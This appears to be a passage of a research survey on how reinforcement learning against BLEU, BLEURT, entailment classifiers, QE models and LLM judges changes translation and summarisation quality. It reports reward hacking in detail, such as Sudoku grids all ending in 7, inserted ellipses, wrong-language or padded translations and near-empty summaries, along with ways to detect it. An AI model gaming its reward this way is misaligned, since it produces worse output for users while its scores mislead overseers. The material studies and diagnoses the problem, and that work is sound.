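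BLEU with a single reference can rank human translation below machine translation, even over a whole test set. Freitag and colleagues had two human translations of every sentence in an English–German test set. With the first as the reference, the second scored 31.5 BLEU and their own translation model scored 34.3. Yet professional translators who marked errors gave the second human translation an average penalty of 0.39 points per sentence and the machine translation 2.03. If the model improved until it wrote like the second translator, its BLEU score would fall by nearly three points.

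Reference texts can also be poor. In XSum, the reference summary is the opening sentence of a news article, and the rest of the article often doesn't repeat its facts. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023), raters judged whether the article supported everything in the summary, and only 23.6% of the ratings for the reference summaries were positive.

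CNN/Daily Mail has a similar problem, because its references are highlights that news sites often wrote for people who had already seen the headline. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that their labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to these highlights. In 20 cases they examined where the preference was strong, the highlights left out a key point in 13 and included information that was not in the article in 10. A model that stops inventing such details also loses any matches they produced with the references.

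Changes in length or style can also lower the score. If a 20-word summary matches 10 words of a 20-word reference, its ROUGE-1 F-score is 0.50. Cutting six words, three of which matched, lowers the score to 0.41, even if readers prefer the shorter version.

### Translation models trained on BLEURT

In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) tested whether training on BLEURT improves translations or only raises their BLEURT scores. For each source sentence, their model produced ten candidates by beam search, and BLEURT scored each one against the reference text. The update then raised the model's own score for the best candidate relative to the worst. They trained comparison models the same way on smoothed BLEU, a version of BLEU that works for single sentences.

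| Into English from | BLEU, starting model | BLEU, trained on BLEURT | BLEURT, starting model | BLEURT, trained on BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

BLEU fell for three of the four languages and held steady for Romanian, where BLEURT also rose least. Shu and colleagues describe the BLEURT gains as relative increases of 11% to 80%, but this version of BLEURT has no natural zero, so the percentages mean little. The standard deviation of BLEURT across individual translations was 0.48, so the Japanese gain was about a tenth of a standard deviation. Training changed the Japanese translations far more than the others. They differed from the starting model's by an average of 12.3 token edits, compared with 4.7 for German and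 4.3 for Russian. Sentences in all these test sets average about 25 words.

For the three languages where BLEU fell, workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk compared pairs of translations for adequacy, fluency and coverage (whether any of the meaning is missing). Each comparison of two models used 50 sentences per language, and a majority of three workers decided the result for each sentence. The table shows how often the BLEURT-trained model won and lost against the starting model, and the rest were ties.

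| | Adequacy, wins–losses | Fluency, wins–losses | Coverage, wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 21%–19% | 17%–20% | 23%–12% |
| Russian | 26%–19% | 22%–22% | 25%–18% |
| Japanese | 26%–29% | 24%–22% | 22%–20% |
| Combined | 24%–22% | 21%–21% | 23%–17% |

Shu and colleagues conclude that training on BLEURT is "not simply hacking the metric model with unrealistic translations" but yields meaningful improvement. The evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second. The trained model's largest combined lead is in coverage, but with at most 150 sentences, that is about 35 wins and 26 losses. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven roughly three times in ten. The lead in adequacy is about three sentences. For Japanese, where BLEU fell by eight points, the trained model lost on adequacy more often than it won, but by only one or two sentences.

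The workers also judged the translations mainly against the reference text, because few could read the source languages. BLEURT had used reference texts too, so an error in a reference could skew both the workers' judgments and the BLEURT scores. The model trained on smoothed BLEU won 26% of its adequacy comparisons with the starting model and lost 16%, and its BLEU score rose. When workers compared the two trained models directly, the BLEURT version led on adequacy by 27% to 23%. These results give little reason to think the model with the lower BLEU score was clearly better.

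Shu and colleagues also inspected 40 translations, ten per language, for which BLEURT had risen by at least 0.3 and smoothed BLEU had fallen by at least 3%. They judged 25 better than the starting model's version, 10 similar and 5 worse. Most of the improvements were word choices closer in meaning to the reference. In one Russian example, the reference mentioned "recent scientific achievements", and training changed "modern scientific breakthroughs" to "the latest scientific breakthroughs".

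This is their best evidence against crude exploitation, since nonsense that BLEURT overrated would probably appear in such a sample. But the sample is small, and the true share of worse translations among such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 26%. The sample also doesn't show how training changed the many translations on which BLEURT rose by less than 0.3. And BLEURT is still flawed, since Shu and colleagues found that changing only a surname could shift its score sharply.

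For German and Russian, quality probably didn't fall with BLEU. For Japanese, a proxy failure is still possible, because the reward rose but nobody has shown that quality improved.

### Choosing translations by BLEURT

Freitag and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, but they provide stronger human evidence on which translations BLEURT scores highly. Like Pombal and colleagues, they used minimum Bayes risk decoding, but with 1,000 samples per sentence instead of 20, and they tried several metrics for choosing among the samples. One of the metrics, YiSi, compares words by their representations in a neural network. Professional translators then marked errors in the English–German results.

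| How the system chose its output | BLEU | BLEURT | Human error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.030 |
| Most similar by BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.855 |
| Most similar by YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.445 |
| Most similar by BLEURT, older version | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.571 |
| Most similar by BLEURT, newer version | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.661 |

With the newer version of BLEURT, the BLEU score fell by 8.9 points while the human error score improved by a statistically significant 18%. Major errors caused by terms that didn't fit the context fell from 151 to 98, and major omissions fell from 18 to 7. With YiSi, BLEU barely changed but the human error score got worse.

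The same procedure failed with a weaker translation model. Freitag and colleagues repeated the test with a model a quarter the size and asked professional translators to rate the translations from 0 to 6.

| Model | BLEU, beam search → chosen by BLEURT | BLEURT | Human rating (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 375 million parameters | 34.3 → 25.4 | 71.6 → 79.0 | 4.47 → 4.67 |
| 93 million parameters | 32.2 → 21.8 | 69.7 → 70.5 | 4.31 → 3.55 |

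BLEU fell by around nine or ten points and BLEURT rose for both models, but the large model's translations got better and the small model's got much worse. Freitag and colleagues blame the quality of the small model's samples. The small model's BLEURT rose by only 0.8 points, much less than the large model's.

### Summaries that keep to the article

Roit and colleagues tried to stop summarisation models from making things up. Their reward came from an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. The reward increased with the estimated probability that the summary followed from the article, and it used no reference summaries. A KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point, an 11-billion-parameter T5 model that had already had supervised training on XSum.

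They trained two main versions. The cautious version gave the KL penalty twice the weight and sampled at a low temperature, which favours probable tokens. The freer version had the smaller penalty and a higher temperature. Three raters then answered yes or no to four questions about each model's summaries of 100 articles.

| | Starting model | Cautious version | Freer version | XSum references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
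| Entailed, according to the classifier (%) | 63.9 | 83.2 | 94.7 | – |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 | – |
| ROUGE-L | 37.6 | 37.3 | 34.8 | – |
| Average length (tokens) | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 | – |
| Summary words also in the article (%) | 68.9 | 72.1 | 75.0 | – |
| Human: article supports it (%) | 27.3 | 39.0 | 56.6 | 23.6 |
| Human: covers what matters (%) | 61.6 | 70.6 | 78.0 | 62.6 |
| Human: concise (%) | 35.0 | 45.3 | 61.0 | 30.3 |
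| Human: comprehensible (%) | 99.0 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 99.3 |

As the reward gained influence, ROUGE fell and the human ratings rose. The freer version lost 3.6 points of ROUGE-1, but the share of ratings that judged its summaries to be supported by the article doubled. These ratings have margins of error of about five percentage points, far too small to explain the gains. The summaries used more words from their articles but did not copy long passages. A measure similar to the average length of copied passages rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 tokens.

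Shortening alone could explain the fall in ROUGE. If the references are about as long as the starting model's summaries and the same share of summary words still matches, cutting the average summary from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens lowers ROUGE-1 from 45.3 to about 40.8. The freer version scored 41.8, so its words may have matched slightly more often than the starting model's. Decoding probably also contributed, since the starting model used beam search while the trained models sampled, and Roit and colleagues found that a higher temperature lowered ROUGE.

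A second dataset supports the view that XSum's references were part of the problem. On TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts summarized by the people who wrote them, the classifier accepted 94.1% of the supervised model's summaries. Reinforcement learning raised this to 99.4%, while ROUGE-1 fell only from 36.75 to 36.58. Supervised training on TL;DR had not taught the model to add unsupported facts, so there were few for reinforcement learning to remove.

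The classifier still accepted far too many summaries. It accepted 94.7% of the freer version's summaries on the full test set, while only 56.6% of human ratings on the sample were positive. For the starting model, the figures were 63.9% and 27.3%. The gap therefore grew only slightly during training, from 36.6 to 38.1 percentage points. It would have grown more if the model had mainly learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

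The same reward affected the smallest model, with 220 million parameters, differently under the cautious settings. Its summaries shrank to half the length of the references, which Roit and colleagues describe as reward hacking. The classifier's approval rate rose for this model too.

### Summaries that people prefer to the references

Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then used PPO to train language models on that reward. They measured quality by how often labellers preferred a model's summary to the one written by the post's author. The rate was 61% for a reinforcement-learning model with 1.3 billion parameters and 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

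Stiennon and colleagues used greedy decoding for their final evaluations. With this decoding, the reinforcement-learning models had slightly lower ROUGE than the supervised ones, but people clearly preferred their output. At higher temperatures, the reinforcement-learning models had higher ROUGE, so the mismatch between ROUGE and human preference depended partly on decoding.

ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. In pairs of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues took from a supervised model, labellers preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For pairs from their best reinforcement-learning model, with 6.7 billion parameters, this fell to 50%, the same as chance. These pairs were harder to judge, and agreement between labellers fell from about 71% to 60%. But the reward model still matched the labellers' choices 62% of the time, so the pairs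 contained differences that an automatic score could detect.

Labellers preferred the trained models' summaries partly because they were longer. Length explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's advantage over its supervised counterpart. After Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, labellers still preferred that model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time, roughly five points less than before.

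Readers in this experiment liked longer summaries, while raters in the XSum experiment liked shorter ones. The instructions help explain the difference. Stiennon and colleagues wanted a summary to inform someone who could not see the original post, which favours more coverage. Roit and colleagues asked directly about conciseness and told raters to answer "no" for even a slight fault. ROUGE fell in both experiments because each reward moved the text away from the references, in opposite directions.

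The labellers who judged the final summaries came from the same group that supplied the training comparisons, so the reward model may have learned some of their particular tastes. This is less of a concern because the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Much heavier training against an earlier version of the reward model did eventually make the summaries worse.

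### Newer results, and a different kind of gap

In two experiments from 2026, BLEU or ROUGE was lower after reinforcement learning, but only compared with a model that had supervised training on the reference texts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps*, trained a translation model that can look up background information. Half of its quality reward came from COMET and half from an LLM judge. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained a model on Tibetan headlines and Tibetan–Chinese translation. Their reward depended on how close an output was in meaning to the reference text and whether it was in the right language.

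| Task and metric | Before reinforcement learning | Supervised on references | After reinforcement learning | Better model, according to an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese, BLEU | 45.74 | 55.42 | 52.37 | Reinforcement learning |
| English–German, BLEU | 29.40 | 38.18 | 36.84 | Reinforcement learning |
| Tibetan headlines, ROUGE-L | 22.04 | 30.95 | 25.30 | Reinforcement learning |
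| Tibetan–Chinese, BLEU | 39.53 | 60.06 | 45.19 | Supervised |

BLEU rose from the first column to the third in every row, so anyone monitoring these runs would not have seen it fall. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to supervised training favouring the wording of the references and to their own reward not including BLEU. This is plausible, but their evidence that the translations are better comes from COMET, which was part of the reward, and from LLM judges.

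The Tibetan results show that we can't assume text is better when its overlap score falls. Scores fell in both tasks, but GPT-5.2 preferred the reinforcement-learning headlines by 51.2% to 35.1% and the supervised translations by 59.2% to 33.5%. The headlines perhaps improved despite lower overlap because an article can have many good ones. Zhang and colleagues used no human raters, so the result depends on how well GPT-5.2 evaluates Tibetan text.

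*TAT-R1* (2025) added BLEU to a COMET reward for English–Chinese translation. This raised BLEU from 36.12 to 40.98 but lowered COMET, and the example translations were visibly worse. Removing the BLEU term would lower BLEU by nearly five points and might well improve the translations.

Reinforcement learning for translation can produce text that people prefer. In *Mending the Holes* (2026), annotators compared translations from a model trained by reinforcement learning with those from LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an existing multilingual model. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the reinforcement-learning model in 42% of comparisons and LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca in 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%.

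For the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026), professional translators marked errors in translations across ten language pairs. TranslateGemma is Google's Gemma 3 model with extra supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, mostly on learned metrics. At 27 billion parameters, it made fewer or less serious errors than Gemma 3 in seven pairs, tied in two and did worse in one. The ratings don't show how much of the difference came from reinforcement learning and how much from the supervised stage, and the report gives no BLEU scores to compare them with.

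### Gains that hide losses

The clearest improvements came from models that already wrote well and could not move far from their starting point. Roit and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues kept the model close with a KL penalty, while Freitag and colleagues could choose only among the model's own samples. The rewards also measured something readers valued, such as accuracy or support from the article. In two of the experiments, the same reward or metric that helped a large model harmed a much smaller one. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they are a reason to be more suspicious when the starting model is weak.

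Even the successful models lost some detail. Roit and colleagues examined 60 XSum cases in which the classifier's verdict on the cautious version's summary changed between consecutive checkpoints, nearly always from rejection to approval. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail. One early summary reported that police had arrested two people "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy's death at a water park, and a later one mentioned the arrests but not the reason. Leaving out a detail removes the risk of getting it wrong. The raters gave the trained models higher marks for covering what matters, so the omissions seem not to have bothered them much, but this one would matter to a reader who wanted to know why the two people were arrested.

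A learned metric can also improve when human ratings do not. TranslateGemma was trained with MetricX as part of its reward, and its English–German error score on that metric improved from 1.63 to 1.19. On a different test set, professional translators gave TranslateGemma's translations a penalty of 2.3, compared with 2.2 for Gemma 3's.

The one clear setback was Japanese–English, where the human penalty rose from 11.6 to 13.4. The Google team traced the rise to mistranslated names and found that other kinds of error had become less of a problem. If the translators had judged only grammar and style, they would probably have rated the model higher than the one it replaced.

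## How a learned reward comes to overrate bad text

Before training on a learned reward, a team usually tests it on examples held back from the reward's own training data. A reward can be right about more than 99% of those examples and still give high scores to bad text during the run. Suppose we sort texts into groups, where group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of all texts and the reward is right about a fraction $a_g$ of it. Then

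$$\text{accuracy}=\sum_g p_g\,a_g.$$

If one kind of text is rare in the test set, the reward can be wrong about every example of it and still have an accuracy close to 100%. Training then changes how common each kind is, favouring those that the reward scores too highly.

Pang and colleagues showed in 2022 that a learned reward can overrate bad text, using small models of at most about 400 million parameters. They describe three causes: systematic labelling mistakes, accidental correlations in correctly labelled data, and kinds of text the data did not cover. They wanted to show that such failures can happen, not how often they do. In most of their puzzle experiments, they chose the KL penalty that gave the highest reward, which makes the model more likely to exploit the reward's errors.

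For each cause, they ran a controlled experiment with Sudoku. They wrote each finished grid as a string of 81 digits, gave the model the first 36 to 80 digits, and had it write the rest. A program can check whether a grid is valid, so they knew the true quality of every output.

### Mislabelled examples

The first reward was a classifier trained on 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. Pang and colleagues planted 500 invalid grids (0.05% of the data) among those labelled valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. This imitates annotators who always misjudge one kind of text, for example by marking every long paragraph as persuasive.

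The classifier agreed with 99.3% of the test labels, but it also accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that Pang and colleagues gave it separately. The test set could not reveal this flaw because its labels contained the same mistake. About 25 of its 50,000 grids would have ended in 7, and accepting them counted as correct. Correcting those labels would have lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about 0.05 percentage points.

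A model trained only with supervised learning completed 74.7% of grids correctly. During reinforcement learning, the reward rose above 0.8 and about 85% of outputs ended in 7, but fewer than 15% were valid.

The formula for the optimal policy, $\pi^*\propto\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$, shows how a rare output can become the usual one. Suppose the starting model ends 0.1% of its grids in 7, the same share as in its supervised training data, and each of these grids scores $\Delta$ more than any other grid. If $p$ is the share of grids ending in 7 after training, then

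$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.001}{0.999}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

The table uses $\beta=0.1$, the largest value Pang and colleagues tried for Sudoku. It assumes that the classifier misclassifies every grid ending in 7 and correctly classifies 99.3% of the others.

| Reward advantage $\Delta$ | Outputs ending in 7 | Classifier's accuracy on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 99.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 98.6% |
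| 0.4 | 5.2% | 94.2% |
| 0.6 | 28.8% | 70.7% |
| 0.8 | 74.9% | 24.9% |
| 1.0 | 95.7% | 4.3% |

The classifier is the same in every row, and its accuracy falls only because the model writes different grids. For the share to reach 85%, the odds must grow about 5,700-fold, which requires an advantage of 0.86. At $\beta=0.01$, the smallest value they tried, an advantage of 0.086 is enough.

The calculation doesn't explain why grids ending in 7 gain on valid grids. Valid grids should also score close to 1, and if both groups scored exactly the same, the formula would keep their ratio fixed. The advantage probably comes from puzzles that the model can't solve, where a final 7 raises the score from near 0 to near 1. The 7 may also be easier for a network with 43,000 parameters to learn, because it works for every puzzle, while a correct solution is different each time.

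Counting final digits would have exposed the problem early, because the share of 7s rose sharply soon after training began. The equivalent check for ordinary text compares each checkpoint's common words, openings and endings with those of the starting model. BLEU would have been a poor way to detect the problem, because a 20-digit output with only the last digit wrong still scores about 95, although the grid is invalid.

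### Random mistakes do less harm

The damage from a reward's errors depends more on their pattern than on their number. *Checking the Checkers* calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is right, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the output, such as a keyword. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors by producing the keyword, which it can't do with random ones. If a reward accepts 10% of bad outputs and rejects 20% of good ones at random, the average reward gap between good and bad outputs shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but good outputs still earn more on average.

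Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter model that stood in for human judges. Adding noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels barely changed how the results improved with more data. The noise was fairly mild, because it mostly reversed close comparisons, and they selected or reweighted stored answers instead of using the reward to train a model. Even so, reversing a third of the labels did less harm there than one wrong label in 2,000 did in the Sudoku experiment.

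*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) directly compares the two kinds of error in arithmetic experiments. When the reward systematically accepted certain wrong answers, training stalled early or collapsed, and the overall error rate did not predict which would happen.

A reward that systematically rejects certain answers can also produce strange text. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a reward that rejected every answer in English, even correct ones. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Once the models had learned to avoid rejection, they could improve at the task itself.

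### Accidental correlations

A reward trained on correct labels can also learn the wrong rule. In their second Sudoku experiment, Pang and colleagues used 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones. A valid grid never repeats a digit in its bottom row, but nearly every invalid grid did, because nine random digits are all different only about once in 1,070 draws. Their classifier got 99.9% of the test grids right, and a classifier could reach about that score by checking only the bottom row.

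They counted what the model wrote during the first 1,500 training steps.

| Output | Number | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 9,638 | 0.999 |
| Invalid, no repeat in the last nine digits | 123,645 | 0.983 |
| Invalid, with a repeat | 13,053 | 0.670 |

The average reward was about 0.96, but only 6.6% of the outputs were valid. Removing a repeat from the last nine digits raised the reward by about 0.31. Correcting the rest of the grid raised it by only another 0.016, so the reward did little to train the model on this harder part.

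The same thing happened in Chinese–English translation. Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on translations in which experts had marked at most five errors per translation. The classifier predicted whether each token was free of error, and its scores served as the reward. The experts had left 98.3% of ellipses ("...") unmarked, presumably because an ellipsis carries so little meaning that it is seldom wrong. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters.

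Pang and colleagues define the return as the sum of the token rewards, none of which is negative, and this may have made the problem worse. An extra token can lower the return only through the KL penalty, and an ellipsis adds nearly a full point.

In another run, the model began to favor the word "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the tokens in the annotated data but was unmarked in about 95% of its uses. Where a reference text said that 66 countries had "reported the evidence" of Zika transmission, the model wrote that they had "been able to conduct the evidence". In a different run, "in accordance with" began to appear often. In slides from 2023, Pang and colleagues compare removing such phrases one at a time to whack-a-mole.

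BLEU fell in this case, from 23.1 for the supervised model to at most 21.0 for the reinforcement-learning runs. But a two-point fall wouldn't have been enough for a diagnosis, since BLEU also fell by more than a point for Shu and colleagues' German and Russian models, whose translations were probably no worse. The frequency of individual tokens was a clearer early sign. When a token becomes much more common than in the starting model's output while its own reward stays near the maximum, the sentences around it are worth reading. Here they were nonsense, so this was reward hacking with an identifiable feature.

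### Kinds of text the data left out

In the third Sudoku experiment, the reward was a classifier trained only on grids ending in 1, so it learned nothing about grids with other endings. It classified 96.5% of the test set correctly. When Pang and colleagues gave it invalid grids, it accepted 0.1% of those ending in 1 and 65.9% of those ending in another digit. After reinforcement learning, the reward was above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of the outputs were valid.

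They found a similar gap in summarisation, where the model had to summarise a group of articles while staying faithful to each one. The reward was a faithfulness classifier with 79% accuracy, and its training data contained no summary shorter than seven tokens. After training, more than 90% of the model's summaries were at most two tokens long. These may technically be faithful, since a text that says almost nothing can hardly contradict an article, but they are useless.

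Tracking average length would have shown this almost at once. BLEU and ROUGE would have shown it too, because a two-word summary scores zero on BLEU, and its ROUGE-1 F-score against a 20-word reference is at most about 0.18. However, both metrics need reference summaries, and this dataset had few. A moderate fall in length isn't in itself a sign of failure, since raters gave higher marks to the shorter summaries from Roit and colleagues' largest model.

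Pang and colleagues trained a German–English translation model with a small version of BLEURT as the reward. The model's BLEURT score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but its translations of source passages longer than 180 tokens became increasingly repetitive. BLEURT's training data contained almost no long, repetitive translations. Of the 247,157 rated translations, only 58 repeated more than 40% of their three-word sequences, and only 0.01% were longer than 180 tokens.

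Among the long passages, very repetitive translations had an average BLEURT score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for those with little repetition. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model exploited this difference, but 0.4 points mainly shows that BLEURT didn't penalize repetition. The repetition could have come from another effect of training, and a control run with random rewards would help test that. They also had no human ratings, so ordinary sentences may have improved while the long passages got worse.

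BLEU over the whole test set probably would not have shown the problem because so few passages were that long. BLEU on the long passages alone might have shown it, since BLEU gives no credit for repeating a phrase more times than it appears in a reference. The most direct early sign is the rate of repeated phrases, measured separately for short and long inputs.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *(N, K)-Puzzle*, compared a learned reward model with a perfect checker on arithmetic puzzles, such as making 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 6. When the reward model chose the best of five answers from the starting model, its choice was correct 60.0% of the time, while a perfect checker would have achieved 61.9%. But when they trained with PPO on the learned reward, without a KL penalty, accuracy improved for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level. Accuracy kept rising when the perfect checker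 provided the reward, so reinforcement learning itself was not the problem. They attribute the decline with the learned reward to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

### Benchmark accuracy and training results

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether public benchmarks can identify a good reward model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which a reward model mostly has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a 0.87 correlation with results on other tasks when each reward model chose the best of 16 answers from the same language model.

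Benchmark scores predicted PPO results much less well. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train a model with each of 17 reward models. The weakest reward models gave worse results, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Some high-scoring reward models did much worse because they came from a different base model from the one being trained, or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues also kept only the best checkpoint of each run, which would hide a late decline like the one in the arithmetic puzzles.

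One reason for the difference is that choosing among 16 answers can make any particular output at most 16 times as likely, so an exploit that starts at 0.1% of outputs can't exceed 1.6%. PPO has no such limit, and in the Sudoku experiment a similar exploit reached 85%.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model can rank every answer correctly but score them all nearly the same, which gives training only a weak signal. They prove that the minimum time needed for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the reward's variance on the starting model's outputs. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. Since the variance depends on what the model writes, the best reward model for one starting model may be a poor choice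 for another. Slow training of this kind looks different from reward hacking, because the reward itself barely rises.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same eight-billion-parameter model in separate runs with two LLM judges that had almost identical benchmark accuracy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but performance on other tasks improved with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B. To find out why, they had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, check the reasons the judges gave for their correct choices.

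| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Correct choices with unsound reasons, RRM-32B | Correct choices with unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

In one example, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because it has bullet points. The judge will keep choosing correctly as long as the sympathetic answers are also the ones with bullet points. But a model in training can learn to add bullet points without the sympathy, and the judge will then overrate its answers.

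Across the judges used for training, accuracy correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.38) with the trained models' performance. Counting a choice as correct only if the judge's reasons were also sound raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. This comparison seems to cover only about seven judges, so the low correlations are very uncertain. A judge's stated reasons may also differ from what determined its choice. Still, of the two scores, only the stricter one separated the good judge from the bad one.

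Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that training with a more accurate judge can produce a worse model. They trained some judges to reason before choosing between two stories and others to give only their choice, and measured accuracy by agreement with a larger reference judge trained on Reddit votes. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But when they used the judges to train models to write stories, the reference judge rated the model trained with the choice-only judge higher in seven of eight comparisons. One reasoning judge also produced a better model at 79.2% accuracy than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

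These results depend heavily on the reference judge. It gave only its choice, like the judges that did better, and came from the same model family, so it may have shared their preferences. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the choice-only side in 42, close to an even split. In one of the higher-rated runs, 94% of the stories at the best checkpoint began with the same line.

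### Larger reward models and larger policies

Larger reward models usually help. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* tested reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, using a 6-billion-parameter model as the true reward. Larger reward models and more training comparisons both led to higher true scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned very little. In 2026, Raychev and colleagues compared five sizes of choice-only judge for training a 4-billion-parameter model and found that the 14-billion-parameter judge worked best. Among the reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion version did slightly better than the 14-billion one. In Lai and colleagues' comparison, only the larger judge led to collapse.

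More comparison data brings diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues found that the best true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

Evidence is mixed on how the size of the model being trained affects overoptimisation. Pang and colleagues cite a 2022 study of traffic control and other simulations, in which more capable agents found more of the flaws in a reward and got lower true reward. In language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that a model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but did not overoptimise more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites another experiment in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion.

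Recent experiments suggest that larger models write better text but still exploit a weak reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters reached similar rewards from a weak LLM judge, although a panel of reference judges rated the larger models' answers higher. As training went on, the panel rejected a growing share of the rubric criteria that the weak judge newly credited, and this share grew at a similar rate for all three models. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that scaling to 32 billion parameters reduced hacking in models that handle images as well as text. Even with a better reward and clean data, the hacking rate at that size was still 11.9%.

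The size of the model being trained may also affect how soon its quality starts to fall. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues' two smallest models were still near their best when training ended at about step 460. Their 4-billion-parameter model peaked at around step 320 and their 8-billion-parameter model at around step 130. This seems to conflict with the 2022 result, where both sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting model. But larger models may move further from the starting model with each step, so both results could be right.

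## Translation models trained on quality-estimation rewards

Training on a quality-estimation (QE) reward needs no reference texts, but researchers can still evaluate the trained model with references, other learned metrics and professional translators. This makes translation the best-documented setting for rewards that rise while the text gets worse. In most of the cases below, the model wrote in the wrong language, padded its translations or invented content.

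### Padding and the wrong language

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used best-of-k fine-tuning with eight translations for each source sentence. It tried three quality-estimation (QE) models as the reward: COMET-QE-DA, COMET-QE-MQM and UniTE-MUP. Each was used to train both Llama-2-7B, a general-purpose model, and NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model with 1.3 billion parameters. Each combination covered one group of languages with plenty of training data (English with Chinese and German) and one with little (Ukrainian with English and Czech), for 12 settings in all.

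The QE models could score a wrong translation above a correct one. For one Chinese sentence, COMET-QE-DA gave 2.84 to the correct translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:". It gave 5.60 to a version that added five invented rules, including "Never drink alone", and 4.58 to a translation into German instead of English.

Such errors were rare early in training and surged later. Repeated best-of-eight selection can produce this pattern. Suppose 1% of a model's translations are in the wrong language and the QE model always scores them highest. At least one of eight samples will then be in the wrong language 7.7% of the time, so 7.7% of the new training examples will be too. If the model learns to match those examples, the share rises to 47% after the second round and 99% after the third.

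The worst results came from NLLB-200 on the languages with little data. The table gives averages over four translation directions, with and without a penalty that He and colleagues added later. They did not report chrF, which measures shared character sequences, for UniTE-MUP.

| Reward | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.2 | 59.4 | 39.5 |
| COMET-QE-DA | 73.6 | 41.4 | 20.7 |
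| COMET-QE-DA with penalty | 79.3 | 65.9 | 49.8 |
| COMET-QE-MQM | 73.9 | 51.9 | 33.0 |
| COMET-QE-MQM with penalty | 78.6 | 65.6 | 48.8 |
| UniTE-MUP | 73.5 | 39.4 | – |
| UniTE-MUP with penalty | 78.9 | 65.8 | – |

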